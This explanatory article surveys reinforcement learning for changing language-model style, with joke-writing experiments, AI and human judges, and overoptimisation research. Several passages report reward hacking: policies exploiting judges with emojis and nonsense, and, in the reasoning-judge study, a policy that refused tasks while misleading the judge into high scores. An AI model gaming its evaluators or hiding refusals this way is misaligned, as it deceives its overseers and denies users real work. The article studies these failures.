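# Using reinforcement learning to change the style of language model outputs, and how far the change carries over

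## How reinforcement learning changes style, and what counts as transfer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two stages. Pretraining fits the model to a vast body of text, and post-training shapes how it answers people. In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, the model writes replies to prompts, a scorer gives each reply a number, and the training procedure makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers rely heavily on this method for mathematics and programming. They also use it to change a model's style, for example to make it funnier, more neutral, more varied or more playful.

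Style means how a reply reads, as distinct from which facts it contains or whether it solves the user's problem. It includes tone, humour, word choice and formatting. It also includes balance between opposing views, though this is harder to separate from content. Variety is a stylistic property of a set of replies, such as ten answers to the same request, rather than of a single reply.

None of these properties can be checked against a correct answer. A program can check a sum that way but not a joke, and even people who try to rate style carefully disagree. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the most "positive and happy" of four continuations of a story. Two of the paper's authors picked the same one 62% of the time, and two paid labellers did so 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

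A judge therefore has to take the place of an answer key. The judge may be a group of human raters, a language model instructed to score replies (an LLM judge), or a reward model, which learns from past ratings to predict how good a reply is. Raters usually compare replies instead of grading them, so developers fit the reward model to make the gap between two replies' scores predict which one raters will prefer. In the common Bradley–Terry form, described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the probability that reply A beats reply B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning, and if A leads by one point, its chance is about 73%.

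Whatever the judge is, training pushes the model towards higher scores, and those scores are its only information about the style. The model may learn the intended style, learn only what scores well, or change in ways nobody intended, and the reward curve can look the same in all three cases.

### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it amounts to a rule that assigns a probability to every possible reply. One round of training runs like this:

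1. Take a batch of prompts and let the policy write one or more replies to each.
2. Send every reply to the judge, which returns its reward.
3. Compute each reply's advantage: how far its reward lies above or below what the policy typically earns on that prompt.
4. Adjust the model's weights so that replies with a positive advantage become more probable and replies with a negative one less probable.
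5. Start again with the altered policy, which now writes slightly different replies.

Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the fourth step to the product of the direction in which the weights must move to make a reply more likely and a number for how good that reply was. The number doesn't show which part of the reply earned it, so if a funny reply happens to open with "Oh, absolutely", the opening becomes more likely along with the joke. Over thousands of replies such accidents mostly cancel out, but a feature that regularly accompanies high scores becomes more likely, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

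Left alone, this loop would chase the judge's score wherever it led. Most style training therefore adds a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model. The full objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is a prompt, y a reply, r the reward, π the policy and π₀ the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the policy's own replies of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), so it grows as the policy more often produces replies that the reference model would seldom produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on KL.

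This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as the starting point of their own method:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by a factor that rises exponentially with reward. If one reply's reward is a point higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by about 7 when β is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A reply with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward. Reinforcement learning on style therefore mostly re-weights what the model could already write, and it can't reward a kind of joke that never appears among the samples.

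Ziegler and colleagues asked their raters only about style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model learned to judge, and it helps prevent mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few high-scoring answers.

Developers of reasoning models and agents have recently been dropping the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies the book, lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those whose 2026 recipes omit it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) justify omitting it on the grounds that a rule that checks a mathematical answer stays correct however far the policy drifts. A learned judge of humour or neutrality may become less accurate as the policy drifts, so there is still a case for the penalty in style training.

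### GRPO, and how an emoji becomes a strong signal

The third step of the loop needs an estimate of what the policy typically earns on a prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a second large model to supply it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares them with one another. The advantage of reply i is

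Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards ) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and every token in the reply receives that same value. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

Dividing by the standard deviation is meant to put all prompts on one scale, but it can also magnify a judge's slight preference for a style. Suppose the policy writes four equally good birthday messages in response to a prompt, and two of them end with an emoji, which the judge likes a little. The scores are 6, 6, 7 and 7, with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Each score is half a point from the mean, so the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1.

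Now suppose two of the messages are dull and two delightful, and the judge gives them 2, 2, 9 and 9. The mean is 5.5, the standard deviation is 3.5, and the advantages are again −1, −1, +1 and +1. Scores of 6.00, 6.00, 6.02 and 6.02 would give the same advantages. Because of normalisation, the slight difference in score due to the emoji produces exactly as strong a training signal as the large difference between dull and delightful messages.

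Judges do favor certain formatting habits. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built 200 pairs of replies for each of several habits, with the replies in each pair differing only in that habit. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with emojis 86.75% of the time, but human voters in the preference data the team examined did not show this preference. Very little data can create such a preference. Adding an extra 0.7% of training pairs in which the reply with a list always won raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

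The obvious fix is to stop dividing. The emoji group would then have advantages of ±0.5 and the other group ±3.5, which restores the proportion between them. Liu and colleagues proposed this for mathematics, where the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, extended the argument to open-ended writing. They treat each score as true quality plus noise, and point out that the division amplifies the noise when replies barely differ in quality. In *RAGEN-2* (2026), the minimum error in the update is inversely proportional to the variance in reward, so for a given amount of noise, halving the standard deviation of the scores quadruples the minimum error.

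Li and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a learned reward model. Dropping the division raised the win rate on creative-writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%, though the error ranges just overlapped. The number of distinct answers per prompt also rose slightly. Dropping the division made little difference on mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, as expected from the argument.

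That repair stops the algorithm from amplifying the judge's preferences but doesn't change them. Correcting them is hard because reward models rely on several surface features at once. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that suppressing one feature shifts the optimisation pressure to related ones, and that when developers penalise length, the most likely replacements are flattery and a confident tone.

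Style can also change when nobody asks for the change and the judge doesn't reward it. The original GRPO formula averages the loss over the tokens of each reply, so each token gets a weaker push in a long reply than in a short one. As a result, training discourages long bad replies less per token than short bad ones, and reinforces short good replies more per token than long good ones. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth in wrong answers' length during reasoning training to this averaging.

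### Imitation, preference pairs and reinforcement learning proper

Some attempts to change a model's style use other methods, and the differences bear on how far a result should generalise.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example replies by making them more probable, without using a score. Developers usually run it before reinforcement learning to give the policy a sensible starting point.

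Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) works from pairs, each with a better and a worse reply to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution above can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two replies to one prompt. Writing Δ(y) for log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) and σ for the logistic function, the loss for a pair is

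−log σ( β · [ Δ(better reply) − Δ(worse reply) ] )

Minimising the DPO loss makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one, and the effect is strongest where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. DPO optimises the same objective as KL-penalised reinforcement learning, but without a separate reward model or a loop of sampling and scoring.

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new replies throughout training, so it can produce a feature that appears in none of the training data and be rewarded for it. Standard DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which makes new features less likely, though it can still exaggerate what the pairs contain. Zhang and colleagues found that a Llama model that already tended to use bold text and lists used both more after DPO, even when the pairs came from a reward model whose training data they had cleared of those patterns.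 Developers also run DPO in rounds on newly sampled replies, which brings it close to reinforcement learning.

The choice of training method may also affect side effects. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert describes an experiment by other researchers on visual navigation, in which a model learned to follow compass directions and then had to follow "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. Lambert's explanation is that a model learning from its own samples tends to settle on a solution close to where it started. The result is a reason to expect style to carry over better after reinforcement learning, but it is not direct evidence, because navigation, unlike humour, has a right answer.

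Any of these methods can train a small set of weights instead of the whole model. Low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This cuts the number of trainable weights in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000. Small projects use it because it needs fewer computing resources.

### The first experiments with human raters

Ziegler and colleagues, then at OpenAI, ran two early experiments that still serve as the template. They had a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue excerpts from novels by 24 tokens each. The target style was positive sentiment in one experiment and vivid physical description in the other. Labellers picked the best of four continuations at a time, and 5,000 such choices were enough to train a reward model for each style. The researchers then used PPO to train the policy against that reward model, adjusting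 β during training to hold the drift at a set level.

On 1,024 new excerpts, labellers preferred the trained model's output to that of the same model before reinforcement learning 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. Training with four times as many human choices did not clearly improve the results.

For the comparison most relevant to transfer, the researchers trained another policy against an automatic classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human choices in 77% of cases. A score learned from product reviews was evidently a poor guide to cheerful fiction, and only readers who had no part in training the classifier-trained policy could reveal this. The test somewhat favours the policy trained on human choices, because labellers from the same company had supplied its reward. Ziegler and colleagues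 acknowledged this, calling it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who trained it.

Their summarisation experiments show why. A model trained on 60,000 human choices learned to copy whole sentences from the source, and did so in 98% of cases for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 84% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labellers were mainly checking for copied text, which is a quick way to make sure that a summary is accurate.

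### Six tests of transfer

Transfer is the appearance of a trained style on prompts, tasks or judges that played no part in training. The word covers claims of very different strength. In rough order from the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. New prompts of the same kind. A model that practised on one set of cartoons writes good captions for cartoons it has not seen. This rules out memorised answers and little else.
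2. New topics. Neutral phrasing learned on questions about taxation also appears on questions about immigration or religion. The habit has come loose from its subject matter.
3. New task types. Training rewarded one-line jokes, and the model becomes funnier in stories, speeches or ordinary conversation.
4. A held-out judge or human readers. Someone who had no part in the training also finds the replies funnier, or more balanced. Without this evidence, the most a study can claim is that the model learned to satisfy its scorer.
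5. Contexts that carried no reward. Developers reward a playful manner in one setting, such as a particular persona, and it turns up in settings where they rewarded nothing of the sort. If nobody wanted it there, this is spillover.
6. Behaviour other than style. Training for tone alters how accurate the model is, how readily it agrees with users or what it is willing to do.

A model can pass a later test and fail an earlier one. For example, the emoji habit could spread to every topic and task, and to conversations that no judge scored, while human readers remained indifferent to it. Developers want the style to persist in the first four tests, but they often hope for no change in the last two.

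The held-out judge can detect over-optimisation, which new prompts alone cannot. An overfitted model does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, so testing on new prompts exposes the problem. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert contrasts this with over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising even on new prompts but no longer tracks what people want. Researchers at Anthropic tested for over-optimisation by splitting their preference data in half, training a separate reward model on each half, and using one to train the language model and the other only to test it.

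A held-out judge provides stronger evidence the more independent it is of the judge used in training. Two reward models trained on halves of one dataset share any preferences its raters had in common. Two language models may also share preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, an open-source critic model preferred the response with emojis 97.25% of the time, more often than GPT-4 Turbo did, while another open reward model preferred it only 15% of the time. Approval from a second LLM judge is therefore weaker evidence than approval from human readers, unless the two judges are known to have different preferences.

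### The charge that it is "just style"

From about 2023, critics dismissed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed how a model presented its answers without making the model more capable. The strong version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use.

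Lambert answers the charge in an appendix to the book, first by arguing that style is valuable. A retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, and how someone presents information affects what the reader takes from it. Lambert compares replies from two versions of one model, Tülu 3, to a question about RLHF. The SFT version replies in four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO version gives similar information but starts with a definition, then uses numbered points and headings. Lambert argues that many readers find the second reply easier to use, and that making a model more enjoyable is valuable, though a critic could cite the same pair as proof of the charge.

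The second part concerns ability. In the Tülu 3 recipe, the DPO stage also improved mathematics, coding and instruction-following over the SFT version, and Lambert reports broad gains in other open recipes. These recipes were general, so their results do not show that training for tone alone would have the same effect.

Lambert concedes to the critics that many early models rose on leaderboards with LLM judges by giving longer, more heavily formatted answers, but did not gain in proportion on Arena, a site where users vote between rival models' answers. Style could also raise a model's ranking on Arena. In April 2025 Meta announced second place there for Llama 4 Maverick, using a special variant whose answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

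*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the underlying hypothesis easier to test by measuring the length of the shortest program that brings a model to good performance on a task. This program is often megabytes or even gigabytes long for a model fresh from pretraining, but less than a kilobyte after post-training. The pretrained model already had the ability, as the hypothesis holds, but post-training made it accessible with a far shorter program, which is more than a cosmetic change.

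Other results count against the hypothesis more directly. If post-training chose only a format, it would not change a model's judgement, and the sixth test would always be negative. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that post-training altered weights in the early layers of the models it examined and changed how they used a text when answering a question about it. These changes affected the quality of the models' judgements. The paper also points to evidence that SFT causes most of this kind of change, so it cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

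## Jokes and other writing trained to please an AI judge

The easiest way to reward a style is to have a stronger language model score the outputs. This takes only a prompt, with no human raters and no reward model to train, so hobbyists can try it in half an hour. Several have tried to make models funnier this way, and the scores went up, but there is little sign that the jokes got better.

### Three rewards for one joke writer

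In the best-known attempt, from 2025, Alibaba's small open model Qwen3-8B wrote jokes and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored them. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, made the high-scoring jokes more likely. The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, an online reading list on how models lose variety, credits the work to a pseudonymous author called agg.

For the first reward, the judge only rated how funny each joke was on a scale from 1 to 5. Qwen soon did little but repeat well-known jokes. Most people would agree that a classic joke is funny, and the rating didn't penalise copying one.

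Agg then gave GPT-4.1 a rubric, a list of criteria to mark separately, with points for originality as well as humour. The model being trained moved from stock jokes to absurd ones, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. One of these bonuses involved a tiny alien spaceship, and GPT-4.1 gave the joke 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 for originality. The best joke of the run earned 20 points, but Agg didn't find it funny.

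Agg suspected that originality counted for too much, so the third reward was a score for humour alone, with an instruction to GPT-4.1 to take originality into account. The reward again climbed steadily, reaching a maximum of 9 out of 10. One of the two top jokes was about a timeshare in hell. Agg was uneasy about how highly GPT-4.1 scored jokes about people swindled by the devil, so he or she resumed training from an earlier saved copy of the model. Qwen's instructions didn't ask for absurdity, but the top joke this time starts with a cat and a laser pointer, brings in wizardry, portals to a "Realm of Snacks" and mice forming a union, and ends with a LinkedIn message sent by accident.

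Each new reward fixed a fault in the one before. But the only check on whether the jokes were funny was agg's reading of them, which was enough to reject the winners but not to determine whether training made Qwen more or less funny.

A follow-up experiment reversed the goal, rewarding Microsoft's phi-4-reasoning for writing unfunny jokes, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. One output consisted of garbled characters followed by a paragraph explaining that the joke relied on a stale, predictable punchline. The output contained no joke or punchline, but o4-mini gave it 10 out of 10 for unfunniness.

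### Why absurdity scores well

*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely explanation for the talking cats. The study used oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players answer a prompt with a punchline. People and several models, including GPT-4.1, rated answers from 0 to 4 on six qualities. People's ratings of overall funniness depended most on how relatable an answer was, while the models' ratings depended most on novelty.

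The study also included punchlines that had been popular answers to a different prompt and made no sense as answers to the new one. Human raters gave these 2.38 for novelty, slightly more than the 2.32 for middling answers that fit the prompt. For funniness, the misplaced punchlines got 0.68, less than a deliberately serious reply (0.98). A judge that scores humour mainly by novelty will overrate non sequiturs, and a policy trained on its scores will produce more of them.

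GPT-4.1 overrates nonsense in jokes, and later OpenAI models do the same with literary prose. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, on OpenAI models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. Heilig started with three plain sentences about a man walking in the rain and rewrote them with more and more bodily imagery, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models consistently gave higher literary marks to versions that were close to meaningless, even with reasoning switched on. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved in the work, doubted that people are very different. People do fall for pretentious prose, but a policy in training can test thousands of variations on the same judge until it finds ones that score highly.

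### The proposed repairs

Readers of agg's post disagreed about what was at fault. Some blamed GPT-4.1, which OpenAI built for software developers rather than for conversation. Others thought Qwen had found weaknesses specific to GPT-4.1, or that Qwen had its own tendency to write about hell and cats.

The weakness does not seem peculiar to GPT-4.1, since other judges marked the jokes down only sometimes. When one reader asked Claude 3.7 to rate the cat joke, it gave 6 out of 10. When the reader warned it that some jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty, it gave 3 and correctly described the joke as disjointed. Another reader got Claude to make the same criticism, but it still gave a 7. Someone else tried many prompts on OpenAI's models, even telling them that non sequiturs aren't funny, but none reliably brought the scores below 7 or 8.

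The readers also suggested changes to the reward:

- Have the judge rank jokes against each other instead of grading them one at a time.
- Average the scores of three different judges. The reader who proposed this worried that the results would read like jokes written by a committee.
- Show the judge a few jokes with suitable scores before it starts, a technique called few-shot prompting.
- Give zero to any joke that is already in circulation.
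- Require everything before the last sentence to be pure setup.

A few readers tried these ideas as prompts, without training a model on them. Given few-shot examples, ChatGPT produced a passable line about a therapist. The setup rule did worse, leading o4-mini to write a joke about tracing one's family history in a sourdough starter that the reader who requested it could not understand. GPT-4o and Claude both rated that joke above the most popular one on a large forum for clean jokes.

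GRPO already scores each joke relative to the others in its group, so having the judge rank jokes instead of scoring them mainly helps when it would give nearly all of them the same score. A judge that prefers absurd jokes will still rank them first.

### Relevance times humour, and a checklist for wit

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried a different reward using OpenAI's reinforcement learning service. At the time, the service could train only o4-mini and accepted only OpenAI models as AI graders. The prompts asked for short jokes on 300 topics related to AI. The reward multiplied a score for relevance by a score for humour, with a penalty for length.

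Multiplying the relevance and humour scores prevents a stock joke that ignores the topic from getting a high reward, but it also lets relevance make up for weak humour. If both scores run from 1 to 10, a joke with 10 for relevance and 6 for humour gets 60, while a funnier one with 6 for relevance and 9 for humour gets 54. The trained model packed its jokes with topical references, which Greenblatt attributed to the relevance score.

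Greenblatt's grader had instructions to mark down any joke that would work just as well on another topic. Yet the jokes about AI rights and machine ethics both featured a tribunal, a toaster and household appliances that formed a union, much like the mice in agg's experiment. Greenblatt did not find the jokes very funny. The reward had risen only slightly and the run was still going at the time of writing, so the run is weak evidence about what longer training would do.

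Dantuluri's *Jokegen* used a much larger model, Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Dantuluri first gave the model a current, informal voice through supervised fine-tuning on tweets, TikTok transcripts and humour magazines, then broke "funny" down into features that a grader could look for during reinforcement learning. The model card, *jokegen2-1t-rl*, published under Dantuluri's user name, sdan, lists specificity, a turn, compression and commitment to the premise. A grader can tell whether a joke names a particular person more reliably than it can tell whether the joke is funny.

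After a few hundred training steps, the model ended every sentence with a laughing emoji because the grader scored jokes higher when they had one. Dantuluri added a rule that gives a score of zero for signalling laughter, explaining the joke, hedging or using phrases typical of AI. The rule blocked that one shortcut, but only after someone had noticed it.

Dantuluri's attempts to build preference pairs for DPO failed for related reasons. The most-liked TikTok comments were often just rows of laughing emojis. When GPT-4o-mini was asked to write funny and unfunny versions of the same material, the funny ones were long and manic, while the unfunny ones were often closer to real deadpan.

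Some of the jokes Dantuluri published are good. One calls the New York subway the best transit system in the world because it goes to every neighbourhood, and the worst for the same reason. But the published jokes are a selection, and Dantuluri reports no blind comparison by human readers between the final model and the version trained only to imitate human writing. The wit may therefore come from imitating tweets rather than from the reward. Pangram, a detector of AI-written text, typically scores the output as 0% AI, and this is the only outside measure Dantuluri gives. It suggests that the jokes don't read like ordinary chatbot prose, but fine-tuning on tweets might achieve that by itself.

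### Overoptimisation

The underlying problem is overoptimisation, which OpenAI researchers had measured three years before agg's experiment. Collecting enough human ratings to track it would have cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

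The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d · ( α − β · log d )

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. The formula puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). At e times that distance, or about 2.7 times, the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the policy is worse than the untrained model. Agg's reward curves correspond to the proxy score, so they would have looked just as healthy on either side of the peak.

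Such a fall in the gold score suggests that the proxy has a consistent error that the policy can exploit. Random error would not normally cause it, because if the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, optimising it would still raise the gold score, only more slowly.

Larger proxies and more training data led to better gold scores. The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this might depend on their settings.

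They found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K )

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the policy may spend. Once K exceeds about log M, further drift brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. Extra data raises the ceiling very slowly: going from 5,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises √(log M) by about 8%. That fits Ziegler and colleagues' experience with cheerful stories, where four times as many human choices made no clear difference.

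### Judges that reason before scoring

The reward models in these studies output only a number. One reader of agg's post expected a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before scoring, to be a better judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using a version of Gao's design.

The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as their reference judge. It scored replies to a broad mix of prompts on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these examples to predict its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score straight away, while others first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then used GRPO to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges, for up to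 1,200 steps, and had gpt-oss-120b score the policies' replies to 1,000 new prompts.

Almost every policy ended with close to the maximum score from the judge that trained it. The reference judge's scores depended on the type of judge used in training:

- With non-reasoning judges, every policy improved at first and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty at any of the four strengths the team tried.
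- With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference scores kept rising, slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The best policy in the second result, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored well. But in all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected, it declined to do the task and surrounded the refusal with text that misled the judge into approving it. The judge's instructions already required very low marks for replies written to manipulate the score. The researchers added warnings about this particular trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

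The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares a model's replies with those of a baseline model. On its creative-writing prompts, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5. Among the established models, only OpenAI's o3 scored higher, at 92.4%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared replies in pairs, reached 90.8% through a similar deception. Someone who saw only the leaderboard would have thought that a small model had become an excellent creative writer.

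The study is also relevant to several fixes that readers had suggested to agg. Comparing replies directly, which is close to ranking, took about six times as long and still produced a deceptive policy. When the reference judge wrote a detailed rubric for each prompt, a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge agreed with the reference judge slightly more often, but policies trained on the smaller judge's scores still collapsed.

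Accuracy on a fixed test set also did not show which judges would be safe to train against. That 14-billion-parameter judge scored 87.8 without rubrics, where 100 is perfect agreement with the reference judge, and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the reference judge rated the policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge far higher than the one trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge.

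The result depended on whether the small judge had learned from the reference judge's reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only on the reference judge's scores led to the usual collapse. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed supervision is valuable. Another possible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate another's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so a trick that works on the small judge also works on the reference judge. That would explain the high scores from the reference judge, but not why the trick also worked on GPT-4.1.

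### What a second AI judge adds

That leaves the proposal to use several judges. A panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of replies for which the better one was already known. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

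n / ( 1 + (n − 1) · ρ )

Ten judges, made from five open models with two scoring prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Choosing judges from different companies did not help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models from Google. Mixing strong judges with weaker open ones did make the panel's errors less correlated.

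*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even smaller benefit. Its nine judges were worth only about two votes, and the best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote. The eight judges Dantuluri mentions probably help even less, since the model card names only one grading model, which seems to have applied eight criteria.

A judge may also share blind spots with the policy it scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Some judges also significantly overrated models from their own provider. In Greenblatt's run, the policy and the grader came from the same company, which makes such errors more likely.

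Adding a second AI judge helps less when both judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge wrongly approves 20% of bad jokes. If their errors were independent, both would approve 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.56, both would approve about 13%, which is still better than using one judge. But these figures apply to ordinary jokes, and training pushes the policy toward jokes that the first judge overrates. If the second judge has the same weakness, both may approve nearly everything the policy writes.

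Disagreement between AI judges is therefore more informative than agreement. For every policy trained by a non-reasoning judge, gpt-oss-120b's scores fell while the training judge's rose, which showed that the rising scores could not be trusted. Agreement rules out a quirk that only one judge has, but not a shared one, such as a bias toward novelty, and it doesn't establish that people would laugh. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples to find their shared mistakes. For jokes, human readers have to rate those examples, and their ratings can also serve as the reward, as they have for cartoon captions.

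## Cartoon captions trained on human ratings

AI judges overrate nonsense, so an alternative is to learn the reward from what people find funny. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released eight years of data from the New Yorker's weekly contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon and vote on them. The dataset has more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions. Voters rate a caption as unfunny (1), somewhat funny (2) or funny (3). The average rating is 1.21, and even the ten best captions for a cartoon average only 1.82.

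Zhang and colleagues also used the ratings to train Mistral-7B, a small open model. They fitted a reward model to human preferences and trained Mistral against it with PPO. They also tried best-of-N sampling, which used the reward model to pick the highest-scoring captions from an unchanged Mistral. GPT-4 models then compared ten captions from each method with ten mid-ranked human captions for the same cartoon. The "best pick" comparison used only the funniest caption from each set of ten.

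| Version of Mistral-7B | Win rate, all ten captions | Win rate, best pick |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 10.4% |
| SFT | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| SFT, then PPO | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% |

SFT made the captions worse, probably because most of the human captions it imitated were not very funny. PPO raised the reward model's score but only brought the captions back to about their quality before SFT. The same reward model helped more when it was used to filter captions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model could rank ordinary captions but misjudged the slightly unusual ones that PPO produced. DPO learned directly from pairs of human captions, so it didn't need scores for new text.

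### A humour judge and a measure of surprise

In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) tried again with GRPO, funnier examples for SFT and a second reward drawn from humour theory. The main task was to write a New Yorker caption from a short text description of the cartoon. A second task, using the Humicroedit dataset, was to make a news headline funny by replacing one word. In one human-written edit, President Trump's "first year anniversary report card" becomes a "first year Kindergarten report card".

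Lange built the caption judge on BLIP-2, a model that takes both images and text, so the judge had access to the cartoon itself. The training data were pairs of captions for the same cartoon, each with at least 50 votes and with clearly different ratings. If f(i) is the judge's score for caption i and s(i) is its human rating, training minimises

½ Σ ( f(i) − s(i) )² − Σ m(i, j) · log σ( f(i) − f(j) )

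The first sum keeps the scores on roughly the same scale as the ratings. The second sum is the Bradley–Terry part, where i is the preferred caption in a pair, j is the other, and the weight m grows with the gap between their ratings.

The second reward is the context-based score for value and originality (CoVO), from Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*. They had used it with GRPO on poems, mathematics problems and a benchmark for varied answers, and left its agreement with human judgement for future work. Lange adopted it as a way to capture the incongruity-resolution theory of humour. According to this theory, a joke first presents something that doesn't fit and then lets the audience find a reading in which it does. The score is

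CoVO = λᵥ · V − λₒ · O

V, for value, measures how easily a model can recover the description of the cartoon from the caption. O measures how predictable the caption is, given the description, so subtracting it rewards originality. A frozen copy of the model after SFT supplies the probabilities for both. Each score is the average, over tokens, of the log of the ratio between the token's probability and that of the most likely token at that point. If the most likely next token has a probability of 0.4 and the caption uses one with 0.02, that token contributes log(0.05), or about −3, to the average for O, which raises the reward because O is subtracted.

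With ŝ for the judge's score, the full reward is

r = α · ŝ + β · CoVO, where β = 1 − α

Lange tested the judge alone, CoVO alone, each half of CoVO alone, and an equal mixture of the judge and CoVO. Lange trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, first with SFT on the top tenth of human captions (about 70,000) and then with GRPO in groups of eight captions.

### How the judge errs

On cartoons from outside the training data, the judge picked the caption people preferred in 64.65% of pairs. That is respectable, since paid workers in the 2024 study managed about 61% on a similar task and GPT-4 Turbo 67%. But these pairs had clear winners. When Lange had the judge rank a cartoon's captions, its ranking correlated only weakly with the human one (Kendall's τ = 0.13), which means the judge put roughly 56% of pairs in the right order. GRPO depends on this harder kind of ranking because it compares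 captions that one model wrote for one cartoon.

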